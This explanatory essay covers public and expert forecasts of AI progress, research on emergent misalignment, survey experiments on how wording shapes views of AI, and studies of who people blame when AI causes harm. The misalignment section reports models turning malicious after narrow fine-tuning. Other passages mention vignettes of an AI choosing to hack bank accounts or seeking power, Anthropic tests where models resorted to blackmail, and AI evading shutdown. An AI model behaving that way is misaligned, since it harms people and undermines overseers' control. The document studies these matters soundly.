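| Expect AI to have a positive impact on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. With more than seven months left in the year, that result already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two groups' forecasts.

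These results don't establish that the experts made better forecasts. The medians were at most half an hour apart, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the measure itself. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% (METR, 2026). The survey also stayed open for three days after the Mythos result came out, so a few respondents may have known it. Further models could still raise the record before the end of the year. If the record ended the year at six hours, all three medians would be 2.5 to 3 hours too low, and the experts' advantage would hardly matter.

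A forecaster who simply extended the existing trend would have predicted about six hours. METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and says that the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. There are 255 days between 20 April and 31 December, so starting from 1.5 hours, the trend gives 1.5 × 2^(255/131), or about 5.8 hours. METR's older and slower estimate, a doubling every 165 days, gives 4.4 hours. All three groups' medians were below both figures. The groups may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but by May there was little sign of one.

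The groups differ much more in their long-range forecasts. On the 131-day trend, the 80% horizon would reach eight hours around March 2027. The experts' median was about three years later than that, and the public's was about ten years later. The public's two answers also fit together oddly, since they imply that the horizon would double by the end of 2026 and then take about another decade to grow from three hours to eight. Perhaps people found it easy to say what would happen in the next few months but had little idea how to extend the trend further. Technical knowledge can't fully explain the differences between the groups, because the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did.

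Experts have also raised their estimates of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people in both 2025 and 2026 to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, rising from 7.18 to 7.25.

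The public thus expected slower progress and worse effects, as in Loakman and Lin's survey. But none of these questions tests whether anyone can foresee an emergent ability. The time horizon is an average over tasks that METR chose in advance, so someone could forecast it exactly and still miss a skill that none of the tasks covers.

### A result that researchers did not predict

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, called fine-tuning. In each training example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model sometimes gave malicious advice or praised Nazis in answer to questions unrelated to code. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

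In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. His team also ran what he calls "a little survey", asking people to predict the experiment's outcome without telling them it had already been run. They did not expect the result. This is the most direct evidence available on whether people in the field can foresee a particular surprise, but it is thin, because Evans gives no numbers and does not describe the respondents. He does add that the result surprised most researchers.

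"Emergent" has a different meaning here from the one in the scaling debate, though both uses involve surprise. Wei and colleagues compared small models with large ones, whereas Betley and colleagues compared one model before and after fine-tuning, which changed its behaviour rather than its abilities. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour on subjects outside the fine-tuning data. The definition does not mention model size. Evans found that the flawed code had less effect on weaker models, possibly because they did not understand why handing it over was bad. But other narrow sets of bad examples misaligned weaker models too, so the effect does not require a large model.

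The result also shows that developers can choose a model's training data without fully controlling what the model learns from it. This is a different problem from scaling surprises, where developers fail to foresee what a model will be able to do. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers removed the security flaws from the code, and mostly disappeared when they kept the flaws but had the user ask for them, for instance for a class on computer security. The model had apparently learned what the examples implied about the assistant's character, in addition to the code.

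Evans's team later trained a model on 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life, all true of Hitler, and the model began to identify as Hitler. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Evans, writes that these data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

Such surprises have also happened inside companies. Evans says that Anthropic trained some models for internal testing to answer every request, including harmful ones. According to Evans, these models turned out to have somewhat malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had neither intended nor noticed.

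The effect may be less stable than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) confirms that narrow training can misalign a model, but finds that the outcome depends heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to realign the model almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in the length of the replies. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign and realign the model repeatedly. It is hardly surprising that people failed to predict the result if a detail as minor as reply length can change it.

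Laypeople might even have done better, though nobody seems to have tested this. Evans thinks a generally bad character is easier for the model to imitate than one who is dishonest about code but decent about everything else, because few people of the second kind appear in the text it learned from. Someone who compares AI to a child that picks up bad habits might have guessed, for a fairly similar reason, that the model would generalise in this way.

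### What specialists thought other specialists thought

Specialists disagreed about language models before ChatGPT made the subject popular. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who study how computers process language. It reports the answers of 327 researchers who had each published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Most worked at universities, and 58% were in the United States.

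The researchers were divided on basic questions. About half (51%) agreed that a model trained only on text could in some non-trivial sense understand language, including 61% of those in the United States and 31% of those in Europe. A majority (57%) thought recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, and 36% found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed with the last statement said they would have accepted one about a smaller disaster.

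Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree with each statement. On average, respondents guessed that 49% would agree that models can understand language, which was close to the actual figure. Their largest error in the survey was on scaling. They guessed that 47% would agree that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, would be sufficient to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Researchers who said they were completely confident in their guesses were no more accurate than the others.

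Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of large models had given a false impression of opinion in the field. People who attend the same conferences can misjudge one another's views by 30 points, so a newspaper reader is unlikely to know what experts believe. A pollster comparing public and expert opinion therefore needs a survey of experts, because experts' own impression of the consensus is unreliable.

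The survey is old, so the finding that only 17% agreed is weak evidence of what researchers believe today. The survey also worded the claim about scaling in an extreme form, so a researcher could reject it and still expect larger models to become much more capable.

### Is the public misinformed?

Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to be better informed about AI, and that practitioners need to talk more to people outside the industry. The public is misinformed on some questions that specialists can answer without surveying their colleagues. The 45% of Americans who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database are wrong about how the model works, and so is anyone who thinks programmers write every skill into it.

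Researchers still disagree about whether a developer can foresee a particular skill in its next model, and the answer depends on the skill. Some specialists agree with members of the public who say developers can't, and others with those who say they mostly can. People who hold either view may be badly informed, but their answer alone doesn't show it.

In the University of Wisconsin-Madison survey, 41.5% of Americans accepted the statement that AI "can only do what humans tell it to do". Agreement with this statement doesn't necessarily show ignorance, because some experts hold a similar view. Some of the researchers in Michael and colleagues' survey objected to the question about catastrophe because they thought every "decision" by an AI system can be traced back to human decisions about its data, design and use. They knew how training works and still held people responsible.

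Better information probably would not close the gap between the public and AI specialists over whether AI is good for society. Loakman and Lin found no significant difference between members of the public who worked in technology and those who did not. The technology group had only about 64 people, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference, and some technology workers, such as web designers, may know nothing about machine learning. But the superforecasters, many of whom presumably have no technical training in AI, were more positive about its effects than the AI experts were.

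Specialists and the public may disagree because of their interests as much as their knowledge. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 31% of practitioners thought companies should be able to train models on publicly available data without explicit consent, compared with 4% of the public. The practitioners may better understand how much data a model needs, but, as Loakman and Lin point out, they also earn their living from the models.

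Correcting the factual errors might not make people more confident in developers either, because someone who learns that a chatbot doesn't have a database of answers also learns that the company has no list of what its model can do.

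## Experiments that change what people read about AI

Survey experiments can test whether people would lose confidence in developers if they learned how models acquire their abilities. Researchers give different texts to randomly chosen groups and then ask everyone the same questions. If the groups answer differently, the texts are the likely reason. Ordinary polls can't show this, because people who already know how models acquire their abilities also differ from everyone else in education, work and other ways that could affect their confidence.

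Critics have long argued that words like "thinks" and "decides" mislead the public about AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this claim on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They also asked about loss of control, safety testing and developers' responsibility for harm, so their experiment offers evidence on whether the public believes developers are in control, although it was not designed to answer that question.

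### Five packets of articles

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues collected 900 responses on Prolific from Americans with no computing degree and no course in AI. Each participant answered a questionnaire, read one of five packets chosen at random, and answered a second questionnaire. Each packet contained three articles and was seven or eight pages long. Participants answered three comprehension questions after each article, and the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine right.

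Two packets were about language models and contained the same three articles: an explainer, a magazine feature and OpenAI's announcement of a new model. In one packet, the articles describe models that "think" and act for themselves. In the other, the researchers replaced such verbs with mechanical ones, or rewrote sentences to describe people using the model as a tool. For instance, the first packet says that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second says that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers made another pair of packets in the same way about recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films on Netflix or products on Amazon.

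The fifth packet, on AI's dangers, had unedited excerpts from a report on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulated tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Hou and colleagues included it to check that half an hour of reading can change opinions at all. Without that check, finding no effect from wording could just mean that nothing people read in that time changes their opinions.

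The table shows how much the average answer changed between the two questionnaires, on five-point scales. A plus sign means more agreement that humans may lose control, more confidence in safety testing, or a more favourable view of AI's effect on society.

| Packet | Readers kept | Loss of control | Safety testing | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like wording | 175 of 200 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
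| Language models, mechanical wording | 162 of 200 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like wording | 191 of 200 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, mechanical wording | 190 of 200 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Dangers of AI | 97 of 100 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

### Human-like wording made little difference

Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a ratio:

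BF = p(data | effect) / p(data | no effect)

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the text had an effect as if it had none. To calculate it, the researchers had to specify in advance how large an effect might be, and they assumed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the answer scale. They counted a ratio above 3, for or against an effect, as moderate evidence, above 10 as strong, and anything weaker as inconclusive. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect.

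When the researchers pooled the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between human-like and mechanical wording on 12 of the 13 measures. On loss of control, the data fitted "no difference" 7.14 times better than an effect of the assumed kind. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of no difference at about 88%. The ratio was 7.96 for safety testing and 6.36 for how much responsibility people gave developers when an AI system caused harm. The result was inconclusive only for a question about whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years.

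For language models alone, the evidence of no difference in worry about loss of control is much weaker. The ratio was 1.94 in favour of no difference, and it falls to 1.09 assuming any effect would be half as large. Readers of the human-like version ended up 0.12 points more worried than readers of the mechanical one, with a margin of error of about 0.15. A small effect is therefore still possible for language models, the technology that matters most here.

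Wording may also affect things the experiment did not measure. In a German experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording in a news-style article about AI increased readers' trust in it. But Hou and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which human-like or trust-related wording had no overall effect on how people judged AI products. On present evidence, a journalist who writes that a model "figured out" arithmetic probably does little immediate harm to readers' views on whether developers are in control.

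### What the warnings changed

The packet on dangers worsened readers' views of AI's impact on society by 0.40 points, a tenth of the scale (Bayes factor 147,324), and lowered their confidence in safety testing by 0.32 points (Bayes factor 36.87). It did not lead them to hold developers more responsible for harm (Bayes factor 3.27 in favour of no change).

These people had just read about AI systems that might evade attempts to shut them down, yet their agreement that humans may lose control fell slightly. The Bayes factor of 0.68 was inconclusive.

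Agreement with statements about control fell in all five groups after the reading, most likely because the second set of statements was harder to agree with. Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading to avoid repetition. The three used before were easy to accept: AI can influence people's opinions, people may come to rely on it too much, and it may get harder to override. The three used after went further: AI may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands, people may be unable to control the harm it does, and they may no longer be able to turn it off.

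A fairer test compares the groups with one another, since everybody faced the same change of questions. Agreement fell by 0.14 points among people who read about dangers and by an average of 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems, a gap of 0.58 points. The gap between the dangers group and those who read the language-model packets is 0.21 points. Each gap has a margin of error of roughly 0.18, estimated from the averages and p-values in the paper's appendices. So the warnings probably left readers more worried about loss of control than the other packets would have. The published test could not detect this because it only compared each reader's answers before and after.

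The safety-testing questions also changed, but confidence rose in the other four groups, which makes the fall among people who read the warnings more convincing. The question about society was the same both times.

Participants also described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. After reading the packet on dangers, they described the chatbot in more human-like terms. The paper calls the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor of 2.67 is inconclusive by the paper's own thresholds.

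### Why this does not test belief in unpredictability

Both versions of the language-model packet say that much of what GPT-4 can do surprised the people who made it, and both quote a researcher who says nobody will know what GPT-5 is like until it has been trained and tested. Both also describe how two OpenAI researchers accidentally left an experiment running for days and came back to find that a model had learned to add. The experiment shows that it hardly matters whether readers learn that a model "had an epiphany" or that its accuracy suddenly improved, but it can't show whether learning about the sudden improvement or the other surprises matters, because both versions include them.

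The recommendation-system packets come closer to a comparison, because they contain nothing of the kind. They explain how the systems compare one customer's purchases with another's and how companies make money from the systems. Agreement that humans may lose control fell by 0.72 points after these packets but by only 0.35 after the language-model packets. The gap of 0.37 has a margin of error of roughly 0.11, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Hou and colleagues did not report this comparison and tested only whether the effect of human-like wording differed between the two technologies.

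These results don't establish that people worry more about control once they learn that developers can't foresee what a model will do, because the packets differ in too many other ways. One pair is about chatbots and the other about shopping, and someone who has just spent twenty minutes reading about Netflix may still have films in mind when asked whether people could switch off an advanced AI. The language-model packets also mention "formidable" risks and compare AI to a fast car with a shaky steering wheel, a comparison about restraining AI rather than predicting what it will do.

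One of the later statements also nearly repeats the articles. Readers who had read that nobody fully understands these models were then asked whether AI may act in ways "not fully understood by anyone", so some of them may have been recalling the article. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the score is an average of three statements, and answers to that one would have had to differ by about 1.1 points to produce the gap alone. The researchers have published the individual answers, so anyone could check.

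The comprehension test also removed 16% of people from the language-model groups and 5% from the recommendation groups, presumably because the language-model articles were harder. The remaining groups are no longer strictly random, although their average answers on control before reading were almost identical. Because every group read a packet, the gap could mean that articles about language models alarmed people or that articles about recommendation systems calmed them.

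Overall confidence in safety testing rose at least as much after the language-model packets as after the others, which is evidence against the idea that news of surprises destroys confidence. One of the later questions was whether testing can prevent unexpected outcomes, which is about as close as the experiment comes to emergence. Confidence may have risen because OpenAI's announcement highlighted its new model's score of 84 out of 100 on a hard safety test, on which earlier models had scored 22. People may also have concluded that testing must be useful if nobody knows what a model can do until it is tested.

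### Machines, tools or companions

What people learn about AI can affect what they think it is. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. One video presented language models as machines and explained next-word prediction, another presented them as tools and gave tips on using them, and the third presented them as companions, "social and intelligent beings" that show empathy. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

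The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other three groups. Its viewers rated cognitive capacities such as reasoning at 5.00, against 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional ones at 2.15, against 1.62. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. Most viewers were still far from believing that a chatbot has feelings, since 2.15 is near the bottom of the scale.

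This is compatible with the finding that human-like wording hardly matters. Hou and colleagues kept the facts the same and changed only the verbs, whereas the companion video made claims that the other videos did not, such as that talking to a language model is like talking to a close friend. The two studies also measured different things, and someone can come to think that a chatbot has intentions without changing their mind about whether anyone can switch it off. But people who believe that a chatbot has intentions may be more likely to think that it acquired an unplanned ability on purpose.

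None of the videos covered unplanned abilities, and no question was about developers. The nearest measure was people's confidence that they themselves could get a language model to do what they want, which was 4.70 with no video, 5.15 after the machine video and 5.39 after the tool video. People who watched the machine video also felt more positive about language models than those who watched no video. Learning that a chatbot predicts words therefore did not unsettle people, at least when they weren't told that this method produces abilities its makers didn't plan.

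Nine months later, in August 2025, Chen and colleagues repeated the study with 604 new participants and a shorter list of capacities, and the companion video had much the same effect. Participants also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta, half of whose explanations contradicted themselves. They gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had watched. The one difference was that when Theta's explanation contradicted itself, people who had watched the machine video gave its answer 57% of the time, compared with 62% for all participants. Videos like these may therefore change what people think a chatbot is more than what they do with it.

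### Articles on benefits and risks

A larger survey experiment, published in Science Communication in 2025, tested one-sided articles like those people might see in a newspaper. In May 2024, 829 Americans read a mock news story of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and 877 read one of similar length on its risks. Another 1,330 read only the one-sentence definition of AI that everyone received. The table gives the effect of each article on seven-point scales, compared with reading only the definition.

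| Opinion | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all future problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |

The article on risks had roughly two or more times the effect of the one on benefits. Its largest effect was 0.80 points, about 13% of the scale, which is similar to how much the packet on dangers changed views of AI's impact on society. A 400-word article may therefore be nearly as effective as eight pages, though the questions differed.

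The statement about scientists comes closest to the subject of foresight, but it concerns what they should know before releasing AI, not what they can know. The article covered topics such as job losses and surveillance and did not focus on abilities that developers had not expected.

The effects may be somewhat overstated. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the comparison group had no article to skip. The comparison group was more than 50% larger than either article group. If everyone was equally likely to be assigned to each group, the article groups must have lost many impatient readers, leaving people who pay more attention and may be easier to persuade. The 30-second limit was also lenient, since reading 400 words normally takes well over a minute.

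Reading a single sentence changes opinions much less. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested short statements and pictures in a national online survey. Support for developing AI was 58% among people who read no statement, 59% among those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, and 55% among those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity". The survey was done before ChatGPT, so readers may react differently now, but its results suggest that a passing remark on television about machines teaching themselves would change few opinions by itself.

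### How long the effects might last

All these experiments measured opinions within minutes of the reading or viewing. The 2025 repeat of the video study used new people, so it shows that the companion video still worked nine months later, but not that its effect lasts that long in anyone who watches it. The effect may even wear off quickly, because a few minutes with Theta, a chatbot that contradicts itself, seems to have undone part of it. Among people who watched the companion video, those who had already worked through Theta's answers rated language models' cognitive capacities at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not.

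Outside an experiment, people may see hundreds of items about AI in a year, many of which contradict one another. Hou and colleagues note that effects too small to detect in one session could add up if the items all point the same way. But their participants earned $16.50 for reading carefully and took a test on every article, so someone scrolling through headlines will take in less than they did.

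### How to test belief in unpredictability

None of these experiments varied only whether a developer had foreseen an ability. A new experiment could do this with a short news story about an invented company whose new chatbot can find security flaws in software. In one version, the company's engineers would forecast this ability before training. In another, they would discover it when they tested the finished model. The ability and its dangers would be the same in both. A third version would not mention whether the engineers had expected the ability, to show whether the forecast reassures readers or the surprise alarms them.

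A surprise could worry people because they assume a company can't restrain what it did not foresee. To separate foresight from restraint, researchers would tell half the readers of each of the first two versions that the company's safeguards reliably block the ability, and the other half that users keep getting around them. If surprise adds to people's worry only when the safeguards fail, they are worried about restraint. If it does so even when the safeguards work, they care about foresight for its own sake.

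Such an experiment need not be very large. The smallest difference that a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting is about

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of readers on each side. The results of Hou and colleagues on loss of control imply a σ of about 0.8. With 1,000 readers spread over the four combinations, 500 would read about a forecast and 500 about a surprise, enough to detect a difference of 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Finding out whether surprise matters more when safeguards fail is harder, and the same readers could reveal only a difference of 0.28 points or more. The version that leaves the matter out would need another 250 people or so.

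Everyone should get the same questions, worded without phrases from the story. Separate questions would ask whether developers can choose, predict and restrain what their models do. Another would ask whether the company is willing to make the effort, because readers may take a late discovery as a sign of carelessness. An open-ended question about why the ability appeared would show who thinks the model acquired it on purpose. The researchers could ask the same people the same questions a month later, without showing them the story again.

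## Experiments on who is blamed when AI does something unintended

People usually blame someone for an accident only if that person could have foreseen and prevented it. A driver whose brakes fail gets sympathy if her car has just passed inspection, but much less if she had ignored a warning light. So when an AI system does something unintended, how people divide the blame is indirect evidence of who they think had control over it.

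In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this link with 199 Americans who acted as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. They started from the path model of blame, a psychological theory in which blame for an unintended harm depends on whether someone helped cause it, had a duty to prevent it, and was able to prevent it. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about these conditions and then divided the fault by percentage. When two parties had both helped cause the harm and one met more of the other two conditions, that party got at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. Shuffling each participant's percentages at random would have given 58%.

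The theory was much worse at predicting amounts. Parties who met the same conditions received shares within 10 points of each other in only 37% of comparisons. How people rank the parties is therefore better evidence of perceived control than the exact percentages. Companies may also attract blame for reasons unrelated to control. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

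### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would do harm for which nobody could fairly take the blame. His argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. If a candle burns a house down, its owner is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.
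3. A learning machine picks up its behaviour from examples and experience. Its makers cannot read what it has learned, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn, so they cannot predict or prevent a particular mistake.
4. The operator often can't prevent it either, because the machine is faster or better informed than any person supervising it.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

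It follows that nobody had enough control over some harms to deserve blame for them. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer chose a suitable learning method and programmed it correctly, but could not have predicted the delay because the lift had adjusted itself since then.

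The third step only partly fits language models. Developers can't read what a model has learned, but its weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so they can test the same model their customers will get. The lift kept learning after it was sold, so its maker had less foresight than a chatbot's developer has.

The usual reply to Matthias is that the developer is answerable for choosing to release a system whose mistakes it could not predict, just as someone who lets an unpredictable dog loose in a playground is answerable even if she had no idea which child it would bite. Matthias anticipated this in a footnote, where he allowed that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual did not warn of the dangers. He called this "a different point" and added that there might have been no safe alternative to sell.

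It is a different point, but it closes much of the gap, because a company has full control over whether to release a product. Some of the gap remains, because if a company tested its system thoroughly, warned its customers, and had good reason to expect far more benefit than harm, then releasing it was reasonable and blame seems unfair. The company might still have to pay. Nguyen and colleagues point out that employers are liable under American law for harm their employees cause, and that courts could treat an AI system the same way.

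### When the AI chooses how to do it

Matthias asked whom people may justly blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five experiments with British and American participants on whom people actually blame. In the basic story, a man named Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack into bank accounts. Fifty people rated how much Brown and the AI were each to blame, from 0 to 100. The AI averaged 78 and Brown 45.

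Later experiments varied who made which decisions. The last column of the table gives the average gap between the two blame ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across participants. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Story | Blame on the person | Blame on the AI | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to hack a bank, and it does | 87 | 47 | 0.96 |
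| The person asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 | 0.48 |
| The AI starts to seek power, and hacks the bank to get money | 49 | 73 | 0.44 |
| The AI tells the person to hack a bank, and he does | 87 | 57 | 0.73 |
| The AI asks for money, and the person chooses hacking | 94 | 26 | 1.80 |

The first three stories had just over 50 readers each and the last two about 80. (The reported sizes of the first three groups add up to slightly more people than the researchers say they recruited, so the figures need a little caution.)

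Participants blamed the AI more when it had chosen the crime, but still less than a person who made the same choice (74 versus 94). They seem to have thought of the AI as only partly in control of itself. People may not blame AI less than humans in every setting. Carro and Lagnado cite studies of self-driving cars in which people blamed the system more than the human.

In the third story, which comes closest to emergence, a conversation with Brown set off "an emergent pattern of power-seeking behavior", although he had not asked the AI for anything. Participants blamed the AI about as much as in the second story. With groups this small, the margin of error for the difference is about 11 points, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. More importantly, no participant in this experiment rated the developer.

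A fourth experiment, with 159 participants in the final analysis, added the company that made the AI. In one version, the company knew from its own tests that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors, and a malicious user then ordered the hack. In the other version, the company had skipped the tests, and the user had only asked for money and left the AI unsupervised. Participants rated the company as a major cause of the harm in both versions, and the amount of blame they gave it did not differ significantly between the two.

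People may see a difference between ignoring a warning and failing to look for one, even though the experiment didn't detect it. The user was a criminal in the first version and only careless in the second, which may have drawn attention away from the company in the first. The groups were also small. If the ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was 11 points or more.

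Adding the company lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. Carro and Lagnado take this as evidence against a responsibility gap, since people held a human responsible even when the AI had acted by itself. They are right about how people assign responsibility, but this doesn't answer Matthias's argument, because the company had been negligent or worse in both versions and he could have blamed it too.

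According to Carro and Lagnado, Joo (2024) found that people who thought of an AI as having a mind blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports a negative result from an attempt to change how autonomous an AI seemed, but notes that autonomy could still matter. In the same research, people who mentioned the developer or user when explaining their verdict on an AI blamed the AI less. This accounted for about 6% of the variation in blame that other factors left unexplained. The research did not assign people to think about the developer, so the mention may have been a result of their verdict instead of a cause.

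### Where the AI's share goes

Carro and Lagnado's participants rated each party separately, so they could blame both the AI and the company as much as they liked. Nguyen and colleagues had people divide 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that deployed it, which may not have developed the underlying model. Their method better shows whether blaming the AI leaves less blame for the company.

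Each participant judged two of four cases. Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks for both, 36% assigned the AI some of the fault in at least one. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the blame again without the AI. Three participants had initially given identical answers about an author's leaked manuscript, which an editor had given to an AI system.

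| | Author | Company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another participant | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

One participant transferred the AI's whole share of the blame to the company, and another spread it in proportion to the existing shares. The third lowered the company's share and assigned more blame even to the author, whose manuscript it was.

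Of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault, 73% moved at least part of it to the user or the victim, but that figure includes people who kept the proportions the same. The company ended up with less than its proportional share in 27% of the judgments for which the researchers could calculate this, or about 7% of all the judgments in the study. In some of those cases, people may just have changed their minds. The study can't rule this out, because no comparison group divided the blame twice with the AI still on the list.

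Participants' comments show two ways of thinking about an AI's fault. One person gave an AI that had deleted business files 65% of the blame and saw no reason to blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another also blamed the AI, but added that it could only do what the company's settings allowed. Participants gave the AI some fault in nearly 40% of judgments on the two cases where the company had contributed to the harm, and in 10% to 16% of judgments on cases where it had not. Most of them were therefore probably not blaming the AI in place of a company that was at fault.

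### What it means to hold an AI responsible

In their Wisconsin survey, Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI "should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions". Of the respondents, 65.3% agreed, 11.3% disagreed and 23.5% took neither side. A quarter strongly agreed, while at most 7.4% strongly agreed with any of the seven other statements in the set, so people were not just agreeing with everything.

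More than half of respondents (55.6%) denied that generative AI can distinguish right from wrong. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample wanted to hold the system responsible even though they thought it had no sense of right and wrong. They can hardly have meant that it deserves blame as a person would, although their answers, read literally, would let developers escape responsibility.

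Many of them may have meant that the company should answer for what its product does, as an airline should for lost luggage. Others may have meant that somebody should switch off or correct a harmful system, or that AI should have to meet certain standards. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, people's ratings of such duties averaged 3.3 for the AI, 4.3 for the developer and 4.9 for the user. The Wisconsin statement mentioned no one else who could be held responsible. Nguyen and colleagues did offer other options, and only about a third of their participants gave the AI any fault. The samples and questions differ a good deal, but the contrast suggests that the 65% figure would have been lower if the survey had also listed the developer.

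### One harmful answer and three developers

Suppose a man who takes a common blood pressure drug asks a chatbot how to eat less salt. The chatbot recommends a salt substitute that contains potassium, which can be dangerous with his drug, and he ends up in hospital. How much blame the company deserves depends on why none of its tests had revealed the problem.

Perhaps the company had tested thousands of questions about drugs and diet, including this combination, and the chatbot failed only because of an odd phrase in the man's message. In that case, the company helped cause the harm and had a duty to prevent it, but no reasonable test would have caught this mistake. Matthias would say that the company deserves no blame for the answer.

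Or perhaps it could have tested more. Pharmacists have long lists of dangerous combinations, and the company never tried them. Now it meets all three conditions in the path model, and most people should blame it more. One of Nguyen and colleagues' participants reasoned like this about an AI diet plan that harmed a man with kidney problems. He or she at first gave the company no fault, then raised its share to 10% because it could have trained the AI to ask about existing conditions. (By then the participant had learned that a company with even a small share of the fault might have to pay all the damages, which may have influenced the change.)

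The most important case for emergence is a company that did not know about this mistake but knew that surprises were likely. Say its earlier models gave dangerous advice in one of every million conversations about health, always in ways that testing had missed. If the new chatbot has ten million such conversations a week, the company should expect about ten dangerous answers a week, though it can't predict what they will be. Matthias thought that statistics of this kind do not settle who is responsible, because the manufacturer cannot use them to predict which machine will fail. But they are enough for the company to decide whether to release the chatbot, whether to let it answer medical questions, and how closely to monitor it, and the company is to blame if it ignored them.

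Under this last description, a company that says "our models often surprise us" is admitting that it knew the risk, but the statement sounds like an excuse to someone who has the first description in mind.

### Does talk of emergence excuse developers?

The experiments give only limited support to the linguist Emily Bender's fear that talk of emergence shifts accountability from companies to their systems. People blamed an AI that acted by itself, but they also blamed its maker. Including the maker in the story mainly reduced the blame placed on the user. Hou and colleagues also found that articles about AI's dangers barely changed how people ranked the responsibility of the user and the developer.

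People sometimes find the company not at fault. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the diet-plan case so that the company had not contributed to the harm, and in one set of 54 judgments, participants assigned it no fault in 49 once the AI was removed from the list of parties they could blame. One participant's comments suggest that this was because the company had taken precautions, not because its AI was unpredictable. The company had trained the AI to consider health problems, and the AI had advised seeing a doctor.

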